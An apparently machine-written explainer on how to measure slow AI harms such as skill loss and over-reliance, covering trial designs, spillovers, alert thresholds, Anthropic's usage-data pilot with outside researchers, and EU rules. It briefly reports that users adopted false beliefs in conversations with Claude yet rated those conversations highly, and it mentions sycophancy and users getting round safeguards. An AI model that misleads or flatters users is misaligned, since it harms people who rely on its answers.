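Even a perfect record of exposure doesn't show what AI caused, because people choose how much to use it. In the month-long ChatGPT trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, heavier users ended up lonelier, but they had chosen how much to use it. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) note in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that an updated report found no significant effects of the voice modes and topics researchers had assigned at random. Phang and colleagues add that only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited completed the study, so dropout may also have distorted the results.

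Adjusting statistically for age, income and similar differences doesn't reliably solve the problem. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) compared standard non-experimental methods with a randomised experiment on the same platforms. The non-experimental results were biased in unpredictable directions, so researchers couldn't have corrected them by assuming that such studies always exaggerate harm.

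AI products also change during a study, and people use several at once. *Tailored to you*, a trial of personalised chatbots, added participants' self-reported AI use to its analysis to check whether other chatbots had affected the results, and its main conclusions held. This check is reassuring for a trial that compares two versions of a chatbot, but it wouldn't help a study that compares AI users with non-users if the non-users have an AI on their phones.

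Finally, everyone may be affected. People who have never used a chatbot still read emails, news and school reports written with the help of AI. Economists and epidemiologists call an effect on people outside the treated group a spillover, and spillovers can undermine most of the usual remedies.

### Four designs and how spillovers affect them

A developer can create a holdout group by giving a new feature to everyone except a small random share of users. For example, it could leave 1% of accounts without long-term memory for a year and then compare how often the two groups check the chatbot's answers. But people in the holdout group may get the feature elsewhere, such as by switching to a competitor's chatbot. When Allcott and colleagues paid people to give up Instagram, the participants similarly spent all the time they saved on other phone apps.

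Spillovers can make a holdout comparison misleading even if nobody switches groups. Suppose an office introduces AI for everyone except a few randomly chosen staff, and the AI users' unaided skill falls by five points. The office also cancels its training sessions because most staff no longer need them, and the staff without AI lose three points. The comparison shows a loss of two points, although the AI users actually lost five.

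In a staggered rollout, whole groups get a product at different times. Allcott and colleagues describe a study of Facebook's arrival at American colleges in 2004 and 2005, which found that it worsened students' mental health. Because most students at a college could join at the same time, the estimate includes effects on students who never signed up. A university system could study an AI tutor the same way by drawing lots for which campuses get it first. The comparison would be weaker if students at the later campuses already used free chatbots or shared AI-written notes with friends elsewhere. It would also end once every campus had the tutor, so it couldn't measure effects that take longer than the rollout to appear.

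Researchers who can't decide who uses a product can still randomise encouragement. Allcott and colleagues offered some Facebook users $150 to deactivate their accounts for six weeks before the 2020 US election, and offered the rest $25 to do so for only the first week. When only some people respond to an incentive, the usual estimate is:

effect of use = difference in outcomes / difference in the share of people using the product

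If free training raises regular AI use in a company from 40% to 60% and lowers the average test score by 0.2 points, the estimated effect of regular use is a loss of one point. This estimate applies only to people who became regular users because of the training, and they may differ from eager early users. The method also assumes that the training affects only the people who receive it. If trained staff teach untrained colleagues to use the AI, scores will fall in both groups and the estimate will be wrong.

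Difference-in-differences estimates an effect without randomisation by comparing how two groups change over time. Suppose pathologists' unaided scores fall from 85 to 80 at hospitals that adopt AI, and from 85 to 83 at hospitals that don't. The estimated effect is (80 − 85) − (83 − 85) = −3 points, assuming that without AI both groups would have changed by the same amount. If one point of the fall at the other hospitals happened because their new recruits had trained with AI elsewhere, the true effect is −4. The estimate that Stack Overflow lost about 25% of its activity after ChatGPT's release would likewise be too low if ChatGPT also drew some questions away from the comparison sites.

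### Randomising whole groups

Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, distinguishes a local intervention, in which one person changes their behaviour while everyone around them carries on, from a global one, in which a whole society changes. He describes four kinds of spillover from social media, and each has a plausible counterpart for AI:

- Users share content with non-users, as when an employee forwards an AI-written summary.
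- Outcomes spread between people. A reviewer may stop checking carefully because nobody else on the team does.
- Non-users miss out socially, like a student whose study group now works through a shared chatbot.
- Institutions adapt, for instance when a school stops setting essays because too many students use AI.

Felton recommends randomising whole clusters, such as schools or towns, including for studies of widespread access to generative AI. A refinement from vaccine research is to vary the share of people treated in each cluster, because a person's risk of infection depends on how many neighbours are vaccinated. Researchers could assign offices at random to have 0%, 50% or 90% of their staff use AI, then choose the users within each office at random. Comparing users with non-users in the same office would show the direct effect of using AI, and comparing non-users across offices with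 different shares of users would show the spillover. This design would still miss changes that spread between offices, such as a profession lowering its entry standards.

### The cost of detecting a small effect

Researchers often express small effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. On a test with a standard deviation of ten points, an effect of 0.05 is half a point, but it could still matter. If AI lowered everyone's score by that much, the share of people more than two standard deviations below the old average would rise from 2.28% to 2.56%. In a population of 100 million, that is about 280,000 more people with very low scores.

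The number of people a simple trial needs in each group is approximately:

people per group = 15.7 / (effect in standard deviations)²

A trial with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect needs about 390 people per group if the effect is 0.2 standard deviations, and about 6,300 if it is 0.05. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed. Randomised encouragement therefore requires large trials. If only a fifth of people respond to the encouragement, the difference between the groups is a fifth as large and the trial needs 25 times as many people.

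Allcott and colleagues ran trials with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. Giving up Facebook improved people's emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations, a clear result. Giving up Instagram improved it by 0.041, which was statistically significant on its own (p = 0.016) but not after the team adjusted for the many other outcomes tested (p = 0.14). If the true effect of giving up Instagram is 0.041, a study of that size would find a significant result only about two times in three, even without the adjustment.

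Cluster trials need even more people, because people in the same school or office resemble each other. If each cluster has 100 people and differences between clusters account for 2% of the variation in scores, a trial needs about three times as many people as one that randomizes individuals. Detecting an effect of 0.05 would then take nearly 19,000 people, or about 190 schools, in each group.

Testing people before the trial can reduce the number required. If their earlier scores have a correlation of 0.7 with their later ones, adjusting for them roughly halves that number. When an effect accumulates, running the trial for longer reduces it further. The steady loss in the table above would be 0.04 standard deviations after four weeks and would take about 9,800 people per group to detect, but after a year it would be 0.52 and take about 60. Dropout and product changes would reduce that advantage,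 though probably not by most of it.

Researchers can also study the people most likely to be harmed. If 2% of users lose a full standard deviation and everyone else loses nothing, the average loss is 0.02 standard deviations, and detecting it would take about 39,000 people per group. In a high-risk population where 20% are affected, the average loss is 0.2, and 390 people per group would be enough. But researchers need to choose that population in advance, because anyone who examines enough subgroups will find an apparent effect in some of them. Allcott and colleagues, for example, found signs that women under 25 benefited most from leaving Instagram, but they had not planned that analysis.

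### What other fields can lend

Drug regulators face a similar problem after a medicine goes on sale, when millions of people take it and there is no control group. One of their methods is to compare reports of side effects across drugs. If fainting accounts for 2% of reports about one drug and 0.5% of reports about all other drugs, the ratio of four is a reason to investigate. The method doesn't require knowing how many people take the drug. It would work for AI harms that users notice, such as distress when a companion chatbot changes, but it would work badly for harms they don't notice. For example, people who had adopted false beliefs in conversations with Claude tended to rate those conversations highly.

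Another method compares each patient's health on and off a drug, which controls for fixed differences between people, such as personality. A company could likewise compare how many errors each reviewer catches in weeks of heavy and light AI use. This would detect a lapse of attention that ends when the AI is switched off, but not a lost skill, because the skill would be missing in both kinds of week.

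In environmental assessment, regulators who test chemicals separately can miss the harm from a mixture in which each chemical is below its legal limit. A common remedy is to divide each exposure by its limit and add the results. A total above 1 calls for a closer look, so three chemicals, each at 40% of its limit, would qualify with a total of 1.2. Nobody knows the equivalent limits for AI products, and their effects might offset one another, as when one chatbot corrects another's mistake.

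A deeper flaw in comparing AI to a contaminant is the assumption that less exposure is better. Lead doesn't benefit a child's brain at any dose, but many people are better off for using AI. AI products also change every few months, whereas a drug has a fixed formula. Šucha himself acknowledges that people interact with technology consciously but absorb pollution passively. Users can learn to distrust a chatbot or use it to check their own reasoning. Methods for measuring exposure still carry over reasonably well.

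### The warning from social media

Researchers have studied social media and wellbeing for years, with far more data than anyone has on AI, and still disagree. Platformer's *What a big study of teens says about social media* cites a 2019 study of more than 350,000 adolescents, in which digital technology use explained only 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.06. UnHerd's *The case against social media bans* (2026) reports that studies following people over time also tend to find very small negative associations. It adds that young people's wellbeing has fallen markedly in English-speaking countries but is flat or improving in much of Europe and Asia, which is hard to explain if social media is the main cause.

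In the World Happiness Report (2026), Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch draw the opposite conclusion. They combine seven kinds of evidence, including experiments and studies over time, and argue that social media harms enough adolescents to count as harm to the population. Part of the disagreement is over which question to ask. Social media could severely harm a minority, for instance through blackmail or bullying, and still have a tiny average effect across everyone.

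Felton argues that the existing trials can't settle the matter because they mostly test what happens when individuals quit for a few weeks, while the claim is about what happened when a whole generation joined and stayed for years. Someone who has learned to compare herself constantly with others won't unlearn it in three weeks, and her friends are still online. Trials that pay people to stop using AI for a month will have the same limitation, since a month without a chatbot may not restore a skill that took years to fade.

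This is a sound criticism of the trials, but it isn't evidence that the larger harm exists. The Centre for Future Generations' *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society* argues that studies of "screen time" produce small averages whether or not some users suffer serious harm. If so, a small average also isn't evidence for or against hidden harm. The Centre blames platforms for withholding the detailed records that could resolve the question, and wants AI laws to guarantee researchers access from the start.

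Researchers can avoid some of this dispute by stating beforehand what would change their minds, as Šucha does for each of his hypotheses. For example, he suspects that people who hand over many decisions to AI become worse at deciding in general, and says the idea would be weaker if their judgement held up in areas where they still decide for themselves. He also proposes monitoring groups with different levels of AI use for up to three years, and accepts that the case for intensive regulation weakens if exposure predicts nothing beyond what age and background already explain.

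## Setting warning levels and letting outsiders check

OpenAI knew what to do when Astra reached the Critical level because it had agreed on the threshold and the response beforehand. A slow harm rarely produces a single result that clearly crosses a threshold. If reviewers catch 84% of errors in one quarter and 82% in the next, it will always seem reasonable to wait for another quarter's figures. In the interview published by RAND, Boudreaux says the trend matters most, because each decision to delegate something to AI might make perfect sense on its own.

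An organisation can avoid waiting indefinitely to act if, before it sees any results, it sets a fixed baseline from before it introduced the AI, a test for gradual decline, a warning level that starts an investigation, and an action level that changes how people work. It also needs to decide in advance who responds at each level and what they will do.

### A catch rate measured every quarter

Suppose a company's engineers review 10,000 code changes a quarter, and the company plants harmless errors in 200 of them (2%). The baseline is the 85% of planted errors that reviewers caught in the year before the company introduced an AI coding agent.

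The company estimates that 100 of the 10,000 changes contain a serious real error. If reviewers catch real errors as often as planted ones, about 15 get through each quarter. Managers decide that 30 would be unacceptable, which corresponds to a catch rate of 70%. An action level of 70% would be too low, because quarterly results typically vary by 2.5 to 3 percentage points by chance, and if the true rate fell to exactly 70%, nearly half of the results would be higher. With an action level of 75%, the company would notice such a fall about 95% of the time.

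| Rule | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Trend | The last four quarters average 82.5% or lower | The head of code review repeats the test within a month and looks for a cause |
| Warning level | One quarter at 80% or lower | The same, and outside experts audit a sample of approved changes |
| Action level | One quarter at 75% or lower | The chief engineer reduces each reviewer's load and requires a second reviewer for risky changes until two results in a row are above 80% |

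The next table shows invented results for the first two years, assuming that nobody responds to them.

| Quarter | Errors caught (of 200) | Catch rate | Average of last four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 169 | 84.5% | |
| 2 | 171 | 85.5% | |
| 3 | 166 | 83.0% | |
| 4 | 167 | 83.5% | 84.1% |
| 5 | 163 | 81.5% | 83.4% |
| 6 | 162 | 81.0% | 82.3% |
| 7 | 161 | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| 8 | 158 | 79.0% | 80.5% |

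The trend rule detects the decline in the sixth quarter, two quarters before any single result reaches the warning level. No result is more than 2.5 points below the previous one, so a company that compared only consecutive quarters would see nothing unusual, as in the example of twelve releases that each pass.

### The cost of false alarms

Even if reviewers stay as careful as ever, about 3% of quarterly results will be at or below 80% by chance. Over three years, the company has roughly a one-in-three chance of at least one false warning from this rule. If it tracked 20 independent indicators in the same way, it would get at least one false warning in about half of quarters.

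This is why the warning level and the action level need different responses. Suppose an investigation takes 100 hours of staff time and the full response takes 3,000. Investigating false warnings then takes about 13 hours a year on average. If the company launched the full response at 80%, false alarms would use about 400 hours a year, and managers would probably start ignoring alarms. At 75%, the chance of a false alarm is less than one in 6,000 each quarter, so responding to false alarms would take an average of about two hours a year.

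Lowering the warning level to 78% would reduce false warnings to about 0.5% of quarters. But it would also cut the chance of noticing a real fall to 80% in any one quarter from 53% to 26%. Repeating the test is a better remedy, since two false warnings in a row would happen only about once in 900 tries.

If the AI starts making fewer serious errors, the company could reasonably lower its action level, but it should keep the old baseline and explain the change in writing. Otherwise it could lower the level every time a result came close.

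An average can also hide a serious decline in a small group. If trainees do 10% of the reviews and their catch rate falls from 85% to 65%, the overall rate falls by only two points. The Centre for Future Generations argues that governance will always act too late if it waits for the average to move. The company could set separate warning levels for trainees, although each extra group needs more planted errors and adds false alarms.

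### What could justify a particular number

In this example, the action level depends on how many missed errors the managers would tolerate, so someone else could reasonably choose a different level. Other numbers can come from a principle or a practical need.

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes decisions, such as those in democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure. The minimum would depend on what makes a decision in that field legitimate and how easily people could reverse it. They also want organisations and governments to track the size of the groups that can settle decisions, and suggest that the US standards agency NIST could include this among its measures of AI risk.

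The recommendation doesn't give a number, but one can be worked out from a clear principle. Suppose a committee has five members. A law that AI systems must never settle a matter alone would allow two AI members under majority voting, or three if decisions need four votes. A law that people must always be able to decide without an AI's support would allow two under majority voting, or one if decisions need four votes. Either law would also need a test of whether the human members judge independently.

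Moon and Boudreaux also recommend assessing whether an organisation could restore human decision-making. It would need to keep people who have the right expertise and know how the institution works. The organisation can test this with a drill. Suppose a hospital laboratory receives 400 slides a day, of which 150 are urgent, and its pathologists can read 250 a day accurately without AI. They could handle every urgent case during a two-day outage and finish with a backlog of 300 slides. After two weeks, the backlog would be 2,100. The hospital can work out how many slides its pathologists need to be able to read without AI from the longest outage it expects and how long patients can safely wait.

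It is much harder to say at what point a loss becomes irreversible. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) models how human capability and delegation to AI affect each other, assuming that people need practice to learn and that they forget what they don't use. Calibrated to education, medicine, navigation and aviation, the model produces a critical threshold of about 0.85. That figure is on the model's own scale, so a hospital couldn't use it as a minimum test score.

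The tipping point for shared knowledge in Acemoglu and colleagues' model has a similar limitation. The model predicts a collapse only if AI advice is accurate enough and people readily reduce their own efforts in response. Locating the tipping point for a real profession would require measuring how much less its members try to learn when they have AI. But in the model, better ways of pooling what people learn always make a collapse less likely, so this remedy doesn't require knowing where the tipping point is.

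Withdrawal tests could provide more direct evidence. If pathologists whose unaided score has fallen to 78% regain their skill within two months of working without AI, but those at 70% don't, a hospital has good reason to act well before scores fall to 70%. No study appears to have established such a threshold for any skill that people use with AI.

### Dividing the work by who holds the data

No organisation has all the records needed to follow a slow harm from its cause to its effects.

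| Who | What they hold | What they usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Usage logs, release dates, changes to the model and product | What people do after a conversation, and what they can do without AI |
| Organisations that use AI | Review records, results of seeded-error tests, staff skills | What changed in the model, and whether others have the same problem |
| Public bodies | Population surveys, exam results, health and employment statistics | Which products people used, and how |

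Suppose a new version of diagnostic software writes more reassuring summaries, and pathologists at 40 hospitals start catching two percentage points fewer planted errors. Each hospital uses 200 planted errors, so the fall is smaller than the random variation and no hospital notices it. If they combined their results, the random variation would shrink to about 0.4 points and the fall would be clear. They would still need the developer to tell them when the software changed, and a health authority to find out whether more patients were getting late diagnoses.

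A harm can also be spread across products. Someone who uses three companies' chatbots might make almost no decisions alone, while each company sees only occasional requests for advice. A national survey could detect this by asking the same people every year how they make decisions and giving them a short test without AI.

Developers have some records that nobody else can replace. The newsletter Latent Space notes that Anthropic can measure how independently Claude Code works in ways that outsiders can't, because it has the product's usage data. Anthropic also employs many heavy users of its own models. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 people and examined internal usage data. A developer could add regular skill tests to a study like this and, with staff members' consent, link their results to their usage. Its staff aren't typical workers, but the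 company would still have all the evidence in one place.

### Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers

Outsiders usually depend on what developers choose to publish. In *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, Guo quotes Anka Reuel, a Stanford doctoral student, as saying that "there is no independent source to corroborate it." Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, a public platform that analyses real conversations with AI.

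In 2026, Anthropic ran a pilot that gave outside researchers results from its usage data. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* describes the pilot, which included a laboratory at Stanford, another at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Each received an analysis of about 250,000 conversations from April and May. Anthropic believes this was the first time outside researchers had run public, independent studies on an AI company's usage data.

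The researchers chose the questions, and Anthropic's staff helped adapt them for Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the company could review the work only for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and anything that might help people break its rules. The researchers were free to publish unflattering findings. But Anthropic chose the three research groups, partly because it already knew and trusted them, and it paid for all the analyses.

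The researchers saw no conversations, only totals and AI-written descriptions of groups of similar conversations. Anthropic left out business customers who use its Team and Enterprise plans or build on its models, so the pilot provides little evidence about oversight inside companies. It also removed or edited some descriptions, mostly to avoid revealing how users had got around its safeguards. The removed or edited descriptions covered 4.28% of conversations for Stanford, 3.85% for Oxford and 2.96% for METR. The Oxford figure excludes one question, for which Anthropic withheld all the answers because it suspected that poor wording had made the results misleading.

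Shao and colleagues at Stanford found that 56% of tasks affected other people, were hard to undo or had other serious consequences. Anthropic summarises this as over half of conversations, but the figure excludes the 34% of conversations that contained no task. Including them lowers the share to about 37%, which is still a lot of consequential work. The share of high-stakes tasks was highest in legal and financial guidance, at about 24%.

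People substantially reworked Claude's output in 60% of conversations about consequential tasks but only 52% of those with the highest stakes. The share who mainly asked for explanations rose from 11% to 21%. Shao and colleagues worry that human oversight may weaken where it matters most. Asking for explanations could also be sensible, since someone about to sign a contract needs to understand it more than rewrite it. We can't tell from these percentages which interpretation is right.

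A difficulty arose in 49.7% of conversations, and users actively tried to resolve it in 78.7% of those. When users challenged Claude's reasoning, the classifier judged the outcome productive 81.5% of the time. This suggests that many people object when they notice a problem, but it doesn't show how many problems they miss.

The other two groups had only early results when Anthropic published its account. The Oxford researchers found that people were more positive in conversations where Claude was warm, and pushed back more when it refused or disagreed. METR found that newer models seemed to save programmers more time, based on Claude's estimates of how long each task would have taken without AI. METR checked such estimates against known completion times from an earlier study and found that they were correlated.

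The method has some limits that matter for slow harms. Anthropic warns that the AI-written descriptions tend to show behavior in the worst light, so agreeing with a user may be described as "uncritical sycophancy". It advises against using them to estimate how common a harm is and recommends fixed categories instead. Badly worded questions were also hard to detect. Some questions that worked well when the researchers tested them on a public set of chats produced misleading categories with Claude's users.

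Each study in the pilot drew its own random sample, so none could follow the same people over time. Using separate samples also protected privacy, because it made it hard to identify someone by combining studies. Anthropic says it would need to reconsider its privacy analysis before supporting research that follows users. The pilot showed that outsiders can use a developer's records to study their own questions, but it didn't include a study that could detect a gradual change in someone's judgement.

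### What European rules require

A company can end a voluntary programme whenever it likes. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice, however, agree to keep monitoring their models and the models' effects after release. Possible methods listed in the Code include analysing usage records with privacy protections and supporting outside research. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that in July 2026 the European Commission's AI Office told signatories that usage data could complement tests before release.

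The Code also allows warning and action levels. For the four risks that every signatory must assess, developers must define levels of danger by a model's capabilities. For any other systemic risk, they may use different criteria if capability levels are unsuitable. A developer that identified epistemic dependence as a systemic risk could therefore set an action level for how often users accept wrong answers. It would also have to tell the AI Office what conditions would undermine its case that the risk is acceptable.

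The access that the Code gives outsiders is less useful for this purpose. Developers must give enough independent evaluators free access to their most advanced models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Evaluators can use this access to test a model for sycophancy, but they would need usage records to see whether its users had stopped checking its answers.

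The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their systemic risks every year, including risks to elections and mental wellbeing, and to pay for an annual independent audit. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to request internal data to study these risks. The Act covers an AI chatbot only if it counts as a platform or search engine.

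| | Anthropic's pilot | Code of Practice | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary | Voluntary way to meet duties under the AI Act | Binding on the largest platforms and search engines |
| What outsiders receive | Totals and descriptions from usage records | Access to models for testing | Published audits, and internal data for approved researchers |
| Who chooses what to study | The partners | The developer for its own monitoring, evaluators for their tests | Approved researchers, within the systemic risks the Act covers |

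It is too early to say whether the Code's monitoring duties work for slow harms, because the Commission gained its enforcement powers only on August 2, 2026. It can fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models has 36 people (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), and by November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). A small office will naturally deal with incidents first, and a slow decline in people's skills doesn't show up as an incident.

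The Digital Services Act has a longer but mixed record. Platforms published their first audits in late 2024, so outsiders can now read more about how these companies assess risks. But each platform chooses and pays its own auditor, and the law sets no numerical limit for harms such as reduced wellbeing. An auditor can more easily check whether a platform followed a sensible process than whether its users are worse off. The Commission has also had to enforce access to data, and in December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers who sought public data. AI regulators could avoid some of these problems by specifying early on which records developers must keep and which measures they must report.

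### Objections to monitoring and publishing

People may game any indicator that has consequences. A manager who doesn't want to reach the action level might hint to reviewers that a test is coming. An outside auditor can make this harder by choosing the planted errors and their timing, and by comparing the catch rate with the number of bugs users report after approval. If the catch rate rises but just as many bugs reach users, the reviewers have probably learned to pass the test. Anthropic also considered whether someone could distort a study by flooding Claude with fake conversations. It judged this impractical because it publishes the sampling period only afterwards, and the fake conversations would have to be picked at random from a very large volume of traffic.

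Privacy is a harder problem. Anthropic had researchers at Imperial College London spend two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's results. They couldn't, although they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project. This is good evidence that a developer can release totals safely, but it doesn't settle whether a developer should keep a record of how someone's judgement changes over several years, which would be sensitive even if no outsider saw it. A study could instead follow a few thousand volunteers who know what the company is recording. Volunteers may differ from other users, but a smaller study with consent is preferable to secretly tracking everyone. Workplaces can report results for teams and leave out individuals, since they rarely have enough planted errors to judge one person anyway.

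Developers may also lose by publishing. A company that reports a rise in dependence will attract bad headlines, while a competitor that never looked can say it has found no problem. Companies might respond by measuring less or by choosing questions less likely to reveal a problem. The Centre for Future Generations cites a study which found that social media research with industry links shifted attention from platform design to user behaviour. Requiring every large developer to report the same measure would remove most of the disadvantage. A regulator could also receive early results in confidence, but it should publish them eventually, because nobody else can check a confidential report.

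Finally, some people think society should judge slow harms. That is a good reason for developers not to set the action level themselves, but it doesn't justify withholding the records that others need to set it. In the code review example, managers decided how many serious errors were too many, and the people those errors would affect had no say. That may be fine for a company's internal software, but if the code runs a power grid, a public regulator should choose the number.
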